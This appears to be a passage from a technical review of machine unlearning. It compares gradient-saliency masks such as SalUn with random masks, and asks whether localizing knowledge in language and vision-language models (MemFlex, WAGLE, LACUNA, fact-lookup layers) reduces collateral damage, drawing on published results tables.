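| s₂ | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1 | −0.48 |
| h₁ | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1 | −0.36 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 (−0.30 without the mask) |
| d₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median of the six absolute gradients is 3.3, halfway between 3.0 and 3.6, so the mask selects s₁, s₂ and h₁. The last column shows a step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1, which is simpler to follow than random labelling.

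The mask freezes both donkey weights, but gradient ascent would not have changed those anyway. The mask's only effect is to freeze h₂, a weight that could have changed without lowering the donkey's score. Suppose the donkey picture has the same values for the two shared features. Lowering the horse's score by 5 points then reduces the donkey's score by 3.6 points without the mask and 4.1 points with it.

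Different feature values would reverse the result. If the horse-only features were 1.0 and 0.8 and the shared ones 0.6 and 0.5, the mask would freeze a shared weight, and the donkey's loss would fall from 1.4 points to 0.9. The rule measures how much a weight matters to the forget set but not whether anything else depends on it, so it protects neighbours only where the weights they share with the target happen to have small gradients.

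The median threshold also lets half of all weights change, however small the forget set is, which is a loose restriction if minimal intervention means changing few weights. In ResNet-18, the classifier used in most of the experiments, half is more than five million weights. Fan and colleagues tried other proportions and found that freezing 90% of the weights caused too little forgetting, while freezing only 10% caused too much and lowered the quality of generated images. The best proportion to freeze rose with the size of the forget set, and they describe half as a reasonable default rather than a universal choice.

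### What the CIFAR-10 scores show

In their main test, Fan and colleagues delete a random 10% or 50% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compare each method with a retrained model on four measures and average the four gaps. One measure comes from a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. A higher score means that more of the deleted images appear not to have been in the training data. The table gives the average gap in percentage points and all other results in percent.

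| Measure | Retrained, 10% deleted | Random labelling | SalUn | Retrained, 50% deleted | Random labelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on deleted images | 94.76 | 92.39 | 97.15 | 92.09 | 95.20 | 92.25 |
| Accuracy on retained images | 100.00 | 99.67 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 99.55 | 94.28 |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.26 | 92.83 | 93.93 | 91.72 | 91.31 | 89.29 |
| Membership inference score | 12.88 | 37.36 | 14.39 | 19.29 | 41.95 | 16.99 |
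| Average gap | 0 | 7.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 6.65 | 2.65 |

With 10% of the data deleted, SalUn lowers the average gap by 6.0 points, and 5.7 of those come from membership inference. Random labels seem to make the model's outputs on deleted images more unusual than its outputs on images it was never trained on, and SalUn largely avoids this. That matters for privacy, because an attacker could use the unusual outputs to identify the deleted images. But the smaller gap is weak evidence about collateral damage. Accuracy on retained images is practically the same with and without SalUn's mask, and accuracy on test images is about one point higher with it.

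With 50% deleted, SalUn still has a smaller average gap than random labelling, but it gets 5.7% of the retained images wrong, compared with 0.5% for random labelling, and its test accuracy is two points lower. The mask made both measures of retention worse, which the average alone does not show.

CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern when only 10% of the data is deleted. The average gap falls from 20.2 to 7.5 points, while accuracy drops from 99.8% to 97.0% on retained images and from 70.0% to 67.8% on test images.

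Fan and colleagues also added the mask to fine-tuning, gradient ascent and influence unlearning. They tested these three methods and random labelling on CIFAR-10 at two deletion sizes, and in all eight comparisons accuracy on retained images was lower with the mask. Some differences are tiny, but with 10% of the images deleted, adding the mask reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 96.1% for fine-tuning and from 99.2% to 94.9% for influence unlearning. These two methods had forgotten almost nothing without the mask, so the extra damage came with extra forgetting.

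These results don't isolate the effect of the mask. The researchers tuned both the learning rate and the mask size for SalUn, while random labelling has no mask size to tune. A different learning rate could explain much of the change in either direction. The result also depends on how the data is deleted. When the researchers deleted half of the data in five rounds of 10%, SalUn ended with 100% accuracy on the retained images instead of 94.28%, but it also forgot less.

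A softer version of SalUn replaces the fixed mask with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to all weights, which pushes many of the changes to exactly zero. With 50% of the images deleted, it keeps 99.6% accuracy on retained images and almost matches the retrained model on test images. Fan and colleagues prefer the hard mask because the soft version has an average gap of 4.30 points, again mostly from membership inference, but someone who cared mainly about side effects might prefer the soft version.

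### Random masks in an image generator

To show that the choice of weights matters, Fan and colleagues removed "airplane" from an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, using either the saliency mask or a random one. The random mask caused two problems that the saliency mask avoided. The prompt "airplane" sometimes produced noise, whereas a retrained model produces clean pictures of something else, and pictures of several other classes got visibly worse.

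This comparison is directly relevant to collateral damage because the two edits may change the same number of weights. But the evidence is a small set of pictures for one removed class, with no scores. The researchers do score SalUn as a whole on this task, using FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images (lower is better). SalUn gets 11.2 on the remaining classes, the retrained model 11.7 and ESD 17.4. These scores don't show how much of SalUn's result is due to the mask rather than the rest of the method.

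Later results with SalUn on larger generators are less consistent. In *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used it to remove five ImageNet classes, one at a time, from a transformer-based generator. For two of the five, a classifier still recognised the removed class in about nine out of ten images. Removing "Arctic fox" raised the FID of the other classes to 408, while removing any of the other four left it between 15 and 25.

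### Variants of the mask

Huang and colleagues also developed their own method, SFR-on, which addresses the weakness in the six-weight example. It selects weight i if

(squared gradient on F) / (squared gradient on R) ≥ γ.

The squared gradients are rough estimates of Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's outputs are to each weight. To be selected, a weight must now matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. Suppose the retain set is a donkey picture with the same error and donkey-only feature values of 0.6 and 0.5. The ratio is then 1 for both shared weights, 0 for the donkey weights, and infinite for the horse weights, which have no gradient on the donkey picture. Any threshold above 1 selects only h₁ and h₂, so the donkey's score stays the same. A real retain set involves nearly every weight to some degree, so the separation is less clean.

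Huang and colleagues give this choice a theoretical basis by deriving the direction in which small changes to the weights bring a model's outputs closest to the retrained model's. Part of their formula multiplies the forgetting gradient by the curvature of the loss on the forget set and divides it by the curvature on the retain set. The ratio mask is a crude version of this, since it replaces both curvatures with squared gradients from the original model and uses the result only to decide whether to change each weight.

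SFR-on applies the mask only to the forgetting step, so training on retained data can still adjust every weight. In each round, it takes one masked forgetting step and several ordinary steps on retained data, then moves the round's starting weights part of the way towards the result.

To test the mask, Huang and colleagues had a vision transformer unlearn a random 10% of the images in TinyImageNet. Adding the mask to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 98.8% to 99.2% on retained images and from 83.1% to 84.0% on test images. But accuracy on the deleted images also rose, from 95.5% to 97.0%, further from the retrained model's 85.3%. The model had forgotten less with the mask, which may explain part of the better retention. The comparison also didn't include a random mask of the same size.

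Their CIFAR-10 results for SalUn raise a similar problem. Compared with random labelling, SalUn cut the average gap from 11.3 to 3.0 points and improved test accuracy by one point. But it also recognised 100% of the deleted images, compared with 95.6% for the retrained model and 96.0% for random labelling. By that measure, the mask prevented forgetting. The large reduction in the average gap came from membership inference, as it did in the original paper.

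With many concepts to remove at once, masks for separate concepts can conflict. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, replace the binary mask with a score between 0 and 1 for each output channel in the cross-attention layers. They record whether a channel is active (z = 1) or not (z = 0), and whether the input contains the target concept (y = 1) or is neutral (y = 0). The score starts from the mutual information between the two:

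Σ p(z, y) · log [p(z, y) / (p(z) · p(y))],

summed over the four combinations of z and y. With equally many target and neutral inputs, a channel that is active on 80% of the target inputs and 20% of the neutral ones gets about 0.19, using natural logarithms. One that is equally active on both gets 0. Each channel keeps its highest value over all the target concepts, divided by the highest value of any channel.

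This score shows which channels distinguish a target from neutral inputs, but not which ones distinguish it from similar concepts. A channel that responds equally to golden retrievers and Labradors could score highly for either breed. Even so, the full method, ScaPre, did well on a test of five groups of similar ImageNet classes. Deng and colleagues removed two classes from each group and kept the other three. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 5.8% on the removed classes and from 86.6% to 76.3% on those they kept. UCE removed the targets slightly more thoroughly, but accuracy on the kept classes was only 5.6%. ScaPre also limits conflicts between updates and preserves the overall structure of the weight matrices, so these results don't measure the benefit of selecting channels alone.

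SalUn transfers poorly to one-step generators, which turn noise into a picture in a single pass instead of many small steps. Choi, An and colleagues adapted it as a baseline in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) and removed three CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, from two such models. The table gives averages over the three classes. "Removed" is how much less often the model draws the target class, and FID is calculated on the remaining classes.

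| Method | Removed, CTM model | FID, CTM model | Removed, MeanFlow model | FID, MeanFlow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 4.6 | – | 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 74% | 147.0 | 80% | 70.7 |
| SalUn | 61% | 42.0 | 76% | 32.7 |
| UOT-Unlearn | 86% | 7.0 | 92% | 19.5 |

SalUn damaged the remaining classes much less than gradient ascent did, but it also removed less of the target. Choi and colleagues' method, UOT-Unlearn, uses no mask. It penalises pictures that resemble the target and otherwise keeps the output close to the original model's. The comparison puts SalUn at a disadvantage, because SalUn normally trains on the original training images of the remaining classes, which were not available in this experiment.

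Methods such as WAGLE and MemFlex also use gradients to select weights in language models. Some masks use the gradient's sign as well as its size.

### Saliency masks against random masks

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, isolated the effect of SalUn's mask. They made ResNet-18 forget one whole class at a time by random labelling plus training on the retain set. They compared three conditions, in which the weights that could change were the half chosen by SalUn's mask, a random half, or all of them. The starting model, loss, learning rate and number of training steps were the same in all three. They removed ten classes from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, with three random seeds for each.

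All three conditions reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, so the main question was whether the class could still be recovered from the model's internal features. Habbati and colleagues first tested this with "prototype recovery". They averaged the feature vectors of five images of the forgotten class and checked how many other images of that class they could identify by their closeness to this average. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's features.

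| Model | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

An ordinary statistical test can miss a real difference when there is too little data. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. On CIFAR-10, every pair of conditions passed. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery varied too much between classes for a conclusive result, but every pair passed with the linear probe, where differences were at most 0.6 points.

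Five points is a generous margin for the linear probe, because the whole range between unlearning and retraining is about that size. On CIFAR-100, the probe recovers 92.5% of the forgotten class from the SalUn model and 87.4% from the retrained model. The conclusion probably holds anyway, because the measured differences are so small. It also held in a smaller test of other mask sizes, where neither mask had a consistent advantage, even when only 10% of the weights could change.

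In this setting, choosing weights by saliency made no detectable difference to how much of the class remained in the model. In all three conditions, the class was far easier to recover from the CIFAR-10 models than from retrained ones.

### Why the masks gave the same result

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to where the gradient is concentrated in the network. Before any mask is applied, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set for CIFAR-10, and about 81% for CIFAR-100, is in the last two of the network's four main blocks and its final layer. They argue that all masks therefore change the same part of the network. Consistent with this, the last block's features changed substantially under every condition, while those of the earlier blocks hardly changed.

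The 92% is close to those parts' share of the network's weights, which is about 94% according to the paper's own breakdown of the mask. The gradient is therefore spread roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and a random mask would also fall mostly in the same region. The gradient on the retain set has nearly the same distribution, at 95% and 79%, so this distribution doesn't identify where the forgotten class is stored.

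To test this explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the final layer, so that only the earlier quarter of the weights could change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and the linear probe recovered the class about as well as before. However, prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 was 59%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn. Changing either part of the network could stop the model from naming the class, but the choice of part affected how the class's images were arranged in the features.

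Habbati and colleagues also compared the masks for different classes by dividing the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.40 on both datasets, compared with an expected 0.33 for two random masks that each cover half the weights. A mask computed from the retain set overlapped with the forgotten class's mask by the same amount. They conclude that the masks select largely the same weights whichever class is to be forgotten.

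The numbers don't support the second part of that conclusion. A ratio of 0.40 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance, so the masks for two classes are almost as different as random ones. The differences could reflect the classes or just noise, and a mask from different images of the same class would help to tell which. In the closest comparison, which used the same images with random labels, the mask shared 80–84% of its weights with the original. The mask thus seems to depend more on the images than on their labels. Selecting weights by squared gradients instead of absolute average gradients gave nearly the same mask, with ratios of 0.83 and 0.94, and the same recovery.

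On CIFAR-10, all three conditions led the model to give most images of a forgotten class the same wrong label, which in all ten cases was the next class in the dataset's list. The model labeled airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and trucks, the last class, as airplanes. The same is true of the six CIFAR-100 classes on which the conditions agree, with apples labeled as aquarium fish and lions as lizards. Habbati and colleagues attribute the shared wrong labels to the geometry of the features, but labels that follow the order of the list need a different explanation.

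The code therefore probably assigned the next label in the list, not a random one. The comparison between masks is still fair if all three conditions used the same labels. However, giving every forgotten image the same wrong label may cause the network to keep those images grouped together, which could explain some of the high recovery on CIFAR-10.

### What this means for retained classes

Habbati and colleagues report accuracy on retained classes only for the experiment on the earlier blocks, not for their three main conditions. Their results therefore can't show whether a saliency mask protects other classes better than a random mask does. In the experiment on the earlier blocks, accuracy on retained classes matched the retrained model's at the normal learning rate and fell by three to six points on CIFAR-100 at three times that rate.

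These results weaken the usual argument for expecting the mask to protect other concepts, that it finds the weights responsible for the target and leaves everything else alone. Changing a random half of the weights worked just as well for forgetting. Saliency could still reduce side effects, since two edits that remove the target equally well can do different amounts of harm, as the horse-and-donkey model shows. The pictures from the CIFAR-10 generator suggest that saliency may reduce side effects in image generation.

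In classifiers, there is little sign that SalUn's gradient mask reduces damage to retained classes. When Fan and colleagues removed a whole CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on retained images was 99.92% with random labelling and 99.93% with SalUn. Training on the retain set had already prevented almost all the measurable damage, so the mask could improve little. It did improve forgetting, with accuracy on the removed class at 0.1%, compared with 10.7% for random labelling.

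Dolgova and Stich looked more closely at neighbours in their couch experiment, where a model unlearned with SalUn recognised fewer of the retained and new couches than one unlearned by random labelling without a mask. The SalUn model also forgot slightly more of the deleted couches, which may explain some of the loss. Couches are a hard case for a saliency mask because the deleted and retained photographs show the same kind of object, so the weights with the largest gradients on the deleted couches are probably also the ones the model needs to recognise other couches.

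## Locating knowledge in language models before removing it

Gradient masks such as SalUn's select the weights that most affect the forget set. Many researchers who work on language models instead try to find the specific parts of the model that hold the target knowledge, a step called localization, and then update only those parts to preserve other knowledge. This approach depends on whether a fact has a location that a method can find, and on whether changing that location is a good way to remove the fact.

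### Feed-forward layers as memories

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Localization work concentrates on the feed-forward layers because earlier research suggests that they hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Lee and colleagues write the output of such a layer as

m₁·v₁ + m₂·v₂ + … + m_d·v_d.

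Each value vector v is a row of learned weights. The layer calculates the coefficients m by comparing the input with d learned patterns, so mᵢ is large when the input matches pattern i. For example, one pattern might match the name of a certain basketball player. Its value vector would add information that makes "basketball" a more likely answer to a question about the player's sport. Unlearning that fact could mean rewriting the vector.

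Real models are less tidy. *LACUNA* cites evidence that localization methods pick out largely the same units for different memorised texts.

### How the methods choose

The simplest method, Activations, scores each value vector by |m|·‖v‖, averaged over the words of the answer to be forgotten. A vector scores highly if it contributes a lot to the layer's output while the model gives that answer.

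MemFlex selects model components by comparing their gradients on the forget and retain sets. For each forget question, it replaces the correct answer with a random one and computes the gradient that would teach the model this new answer. It repeats this several times and averages the gradients, then does the same for the retain set. It selects a component if its forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from its retain gradient. This addresses a weakness of SalUn's mask, which doesn't use the retain set.

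Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, also use both the forget set and the retain set. They first used a pruning method to rank weights by their importance to the model's general performance. In tests on TOFU, they let NPO change only the top-ranked weights, and forgetting weakened sharply as the number of weights fell. They concluded that a useful score must also account for the forget set.

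WAGLE starts from a hypothetical change. Suppose weight i grows or shrinks by a small fraction, and the model must still minimise the retain loss. How much does the forget loss change? Answering this exactly would require retraining the model for every weight, so Jia and colleagues derive an approximation from gradients. The score for a weight θᵢ is

θᵢ·fᵢ − (1/γ)·rᵢ·fᵢ,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to that weight, and γ is the average curvature of the retain loss. The first part estimates how the forget loss responds when the weight is scaled. The rest is a correction meant to lower the score of weights whose change would interfere with retention.

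Jia and colleagues report that, on both TOFU and WMDP, WAGLE improved gradient difference, NPO and training on "I don't know" answers. But it can restrict which weights change only very loosely. Lee and colleagues let the top 80% of weights change to reproduce the original procedure.

### Located regions against random ones

Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice of region matters. They trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on TOFU's invented authors, then used NPO to remove 10% of the data. In each run, they let only a tenth of the value vectors change, which they selected using activations, MemFlex or WAGLE, or at random.

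They compared whole trade-off curves, because a method can look better at a single stopping point just by forgetting less. The curves use extraction strength, which measures how much of a memorised answer the model can complete. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest exactly, its extraction strength is 0.75. They adjusted the learning rate for each region until the model had forgotten nearly everything in the forget set. Then they blended the edited weights with the original ones in steps of 5%, and measured forgetting and retention for each blend. A larger area under the curve means better retention for the same amount of forgetting.

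A separate measure is how closely the blended model matches the retrained one at the blend where TOFU's utility score has fallen to 95% of its original value. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which values closer to zero are better.

| Region updated | Area, Llama 3.1 | Match at 95% utility, Llama 3.1 | Area, OLMo 2 | Match at 95% utility, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
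| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random regions have the best score in every column. On Llama, the areas for Activations and WAGLE are so close to the random one that the difference could be due to chance, but on OLMo all three methods are clearly worse than random regions. Habbati and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, where a random mask worked as well as a saliency mask.

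On Llama, random regions needed a learning rate six times as high as the regions chosen by Activations or WAGLE. This suggests that localization found vectors with more influence on the forget set, but choosing them didn't improve retention.

MemFlex and WAGLE were not designed to score value vectors, so Lee and colleagues adapted them. To check whether this put WAGLE at a disadvantage, they also ran it on individual weights, as its inventors did, and compared it with a random 80% of the weights. The random choice still had a slightly larger area (0.536 against 0.532) and a better match at 95% utility (−11.40 against −13.54). In two other tests, with 5% of the vectors and with RMU in place of NPO, WAGLE's area was larger by 0.005 but its match at 95% utility was worse.

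### Updating the region that holds the data

These results could just mean that current methods misidentify where knowledge is stored. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the correct location.

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, letting all weights change. The result served as the retrained model.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget set, letting only those vectors change.
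3. They unlearned the forget set either by changing the same vectors or by changing a different random 10%.

They did this with four unlearning methods: weighted gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Other vectors, Llama 3.1 | Vectors with the data, Llama 3.1 | Other vectors, OLMo 2 | Vectors with the data, OLMo 2 |
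|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the right region made no detectable difference. Across 16 comparisons (two measures, two models and four methods), the vectors with the data did better in nine and the other vectors in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. A separate test with invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave areas of 0.482 for the right region and 0.473 for the other (p = 0.44).

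The areas varied between runs by up to about 0.03, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and the high p-values don't prove that the regions are equivalent. The results do rule out a benefit large and reliable enough to justify building unlearning around localization, at least in models of this kind.

Changing the wrong vectors can work because a feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of all its value vectors, and later layers receive only the sum. An update can therefore cancel the contribution of one vector by changing others. The last edit in the earlier horse-and-donkey table works the same way.

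The main limitation is that ordinary models don't learn the forget set through a preselected 10% of their value vectors. Lee and colleagues chose 10% partly because training that many vectors worked about as well as training the whole model, and they hoped this would make the results apply to ordinary models.

### Personal data in known weights

*LACUNA* gives a more favourable picture of localization. The researchers created test models with one and seven billion parameters by continuing the models' original training on a mixture of general text, documents containing the personal details of 1,200 invented people, and questions and answers about them. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the individual weights, excluding a few parts of the network such as the last two layers. As in gradient routing, text about a group could change only that group's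 weights, while general text could change all of them. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models could not memorise the data.

Three groups supply the forget set, and the other three supply the retain set. The data to be removed are therefore in one known 15% of the eligible weights, and the data to be kept are in a different 15%.

This lets researchers measure how precisely a method targets the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of unlearning, such as a larger change, than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A perfect method scores 1, and an indiscriminate one scores 0.5.

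The researchers tested SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which edits chosen feed-forward layers while trying to preserve the model's response to other facts. They also tested OracleGrad, which runs gradient difference on only the weights that hold the forget data. The table gives results for removing email addresses. "Forgotten" and "retained" are the percentages of words or word parts in the answers that the model still predicts correctly, so a low "forgotten" score and a high "retained" score are ideal.

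| Method | Precision, 1B | Forgotten, 1B | Retained, 1B | Precision, 7B | Forgotten, 7B | Retained, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |

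None of the existing methods targeted the right weights much better than chance. OracleGrad made both models forget the addresses almost completely and preserved the retained data. Its results were similar for birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers. SimNPO also made the models forget well, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points for every type of data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. The confined update also generally made the data harder to recover by further training.

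On the 7-billion-parameter model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on all three measures in the table, even though it targeted the right weights no more often than chance. But the probability the model assigned to the retained addresses stayed at 99.9% with OracleGrad and fell to almost zero with MemFlex, which suggests substantial damage that the percentage of correct predictions doesn't reflect.

The design of the test also helps explain the near-chance precision scores. MemFlex and AlphaEdit choose whole components of the network. Because the researchers scattered the forget weights at random, every eligible component contains about the same share of them, so choosing among components can't raise the score. A method could score higher only by changing the forget weights within a component more than the other weights there.

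### Why the two experiments may disagree

OracleGrad's advantage in *LACUNA* could come from restricting updates to the right weights, from its loss, from its settings or from a combination of these. Testing the effect of the restriction requires applying the same loss to other weights, but *LACUNA* reports no run of gradient difference without the restriction or on a random set of weights of the same size. SimNPO and AlphaEdit use different objectives. MemFlex is the closest comparison because it also lowers the retain loss while raising the loss on the forget set, but it trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 200 and weighted the two losses differently.

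Lee and colleagues made the comparison missing here and found no benefit. But the two experiments also differ in how the models store the data.

| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of storage | Whole value vectors in feed-forward layers | Individual weights scattered across most of the network |
| Training on the forget data | Fine-tuning after the model had learned the retain set | Long continued training, mixed with general text |
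| Location of the retained data | Anywhere, including the vectors with the forget data | A separate set of weights |
| Comparison | Same loss on the right region and on a random one | One loss on the right region, other methods elsewhere |

Of these differences, the location of the retained data probably matters most for collateral damage. In LACUNA, updating the forget groups' weights can't overwrite the weights that hold the retained profiles. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retained authors' data may lie in any value vector, including the tenth of them that holds the forget set, so updating that tenth can do as much harm as updating another region. Ordinary training isn't designed to keep the two kinds of data apart, so in this respect an ordinary model is more like Lee and colleagues' models.

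LACUNA also makes the task easier by using different kinds of information for forgetting and retention. For example, a model that must forget email addresses might have to keep licence numbers, but not other people's email addresses. The researchers did this after finding that some methods forgot poorly when both sets contained the same kind of information. The test therefore leaves out the information most similar to what the model must forget, which is usually the hardest to protect.

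The finer unit of storage and the longer training could also matter, but no experiment has varied them separately. The use of personal data is an unlikely explanation, because Lee and colleagues also found no benefit with personal records. Running gradient difference in LACUNA on a random 15% of the weights would show how much of the good result depends on location.

### Layers that look up facts

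Some researchers think localization has failed because it has targeted the wrong parts of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the parts that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. Removing the fact at the lookup stage should work however a user phrases the question.

Standard methods tend to find the answering stage because they select components with a large effect on the output. Causal tracing, for example, runs the model on a question whose subject has been altered so that the model answers incorrectly. It then restores the original activations of one component at a time. If the correct answer returns, that component carried the relevant information.

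To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues studied how three models recall which sport an athlete plays. They trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between about the second and eighth layers, so they chose the feed-forward layers in that range. For facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they identified the components that directly affect the answer, then selected the feed-forward layers that contribute most to those components.

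One experiment made the models forget that basketball players play basketball, then tested whether the models still knew the sports of other athletes. The loss combined forgetting with training on the retained athletes and on general text. The table gives accuracy in percent. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge of the basketball players in a format that wasn't used during unlearning.

| Components updated | Forgotten athletes | Retained athletes | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice | MMLU |
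|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0 | 100 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After updates to the components chosen by attribution patching, the models never completed a sentence with "basketball" for these athletes, but they still picked it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Updating the lookup layers instead reduced this to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. The choice of components can therefore greatly affect how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge.

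The evidence on collateral damage is much weaker. Every update left accuracy on retained athletes at 98% or higher, and MMLU scores differed by less than two points. Guo and colleagues also replaced individual facts with false ones and checked whether similar facts changed. Updates to the lookup layers changed slightly fewer similar facts. When they instead removed individual weights and compared edits of equal size, they found no significant difference on similar facts.

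The comparison with random components isn't entirely fair, because Guo and colleagues reused the training settings they had chosen for causal tracing. A higher learning rate might have removed more knowledge from the random components, as it did from random regions in Lee and colleagues' tests. When replacing facts, Guo and colleagues also tested a closer control, a random set of feed-forward layers, and the lookup layers still gave better results on multiple-choice questions. The lookup layers may therefore have an advantage that the methods tested by Lee and colleagues, which score vectors by activations or gradients, wouldn't detect.

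### Layers that hold facts about people

*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, August 2026) gives the clearest evidence that choosing which layers to update can protect other knowledge. The researchers wanted to remove some invented people from vision-language models that had learned facts about them, such as where they live. They did this without a retain set, since a company that has already released a model may no longer have suitable data. Without that data to repair damage to other knowledge, the choice of layers should matter more.

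They used three tests to choose where to edit.

- **Causal tracing.** They replaced a person's picture with someone else's and restored the original activations one component at a time. Feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the language model had the largest effect at the positions that represent the picture.
- **Weight transplants.** To check that these layers hold the facts and don't just pass them on, they copied weights from the trained model into one that had never seen the people. Copying the feed-forward weights restored about 80% of what copying both types of layer did, compared with 58% for the attention weights.
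- **Overlap with vision.** They compared the weights that matter for questions such as "Where does this person live?" with those that matter for questions such as "What color is this person's hair?" Among the parts of the model they tested, the feed-forward layers of the language model had the least overlap.

Ko and colleagues then ran NPO on different sets of layers in Qwen2.5-VL, which has seven billion parameters and 28 layers. The chosen set contains the seven feed-forward layers with the largest effect in causal tracing, and the other feed-forward sets also contain seven layers each. The table shows the percentage of answers that contain a correct fact, and how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct answers for retained people.

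| Layers updated | Facts about removed people | Facts about retained people | Overlap, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0 | 83.4 | 0.681 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 | 0.547 |
| Chosen feed-forward layers | 50.0 | 76.8 | 0.650 |
| Feed-forward layers with medium effect | 66.0 | 72.3 | 0.554 |
| Feed-forward layers with least effect | 16.0 | 17.2 | 0.167 |
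| Random feed-forward layers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| Attention layers with large effect | 74.0 | 76.5 | 0.618 |

Updating only the chosen layers removed more facts about the target people and preserved more facts about the others than updating the whole language model did. Updating random layers destroyed nearly all the knowledge the test measures.

The collapse was so complete that it probably reflects the training settings as much as the choice of layers. Updating the whole language model, which includes any random set of layers, did far less harm. Ko and colleagues excluded the first two layers from their own selection, and if the random sets could include them, that may explain part of the collapse. A lower learning rate might also have prevented it. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each region and compared trade-off curves, whereas Ko and colleagues report one result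 per set of layers, from runs with a single fixed seed. The comparison between updating the selected layers and updating the whole language model is more informative, because neither update caused a collapse.

Causal tracing selected almost the same layers regardless of whose facts the researchers wanted to remove. When they repeated it on four other groups of 25 people, three groups led to the same seven layers and the fourth differed by one. These layers seem to store facts about people in general, so they probably also hold facts about the retained people. Confining the update to these layers can protect vision and language skills, but it can't separate facts about one person from facts about another.

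The full method also trains the model to keep its original answers about clothing, hair and background in the removed people's pictures. Updating seven layers this way left 36% of the facts about removed people and 75% of those about retained people. The figures were 44% and 74% with 14 layers, and 62% and 82% with three. Updating three layers instead of seven preserved more facts about retained people but also left more about removed people, so updating fewer layers isn't automatically a better form of minimal intervention.

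### Where a fact is stored and where to edit

Even perfect localization may not identify the best place to edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted invented facts into a 7-billion-parameter model, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network. They then built a test that identified a fact's location almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision score.

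They used NPO to remove 36 facts from each place in turn, with about six million adjustable weights either way. Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of them. Editing the place where the fact was stored worked better in only 17 cases, or 47%.

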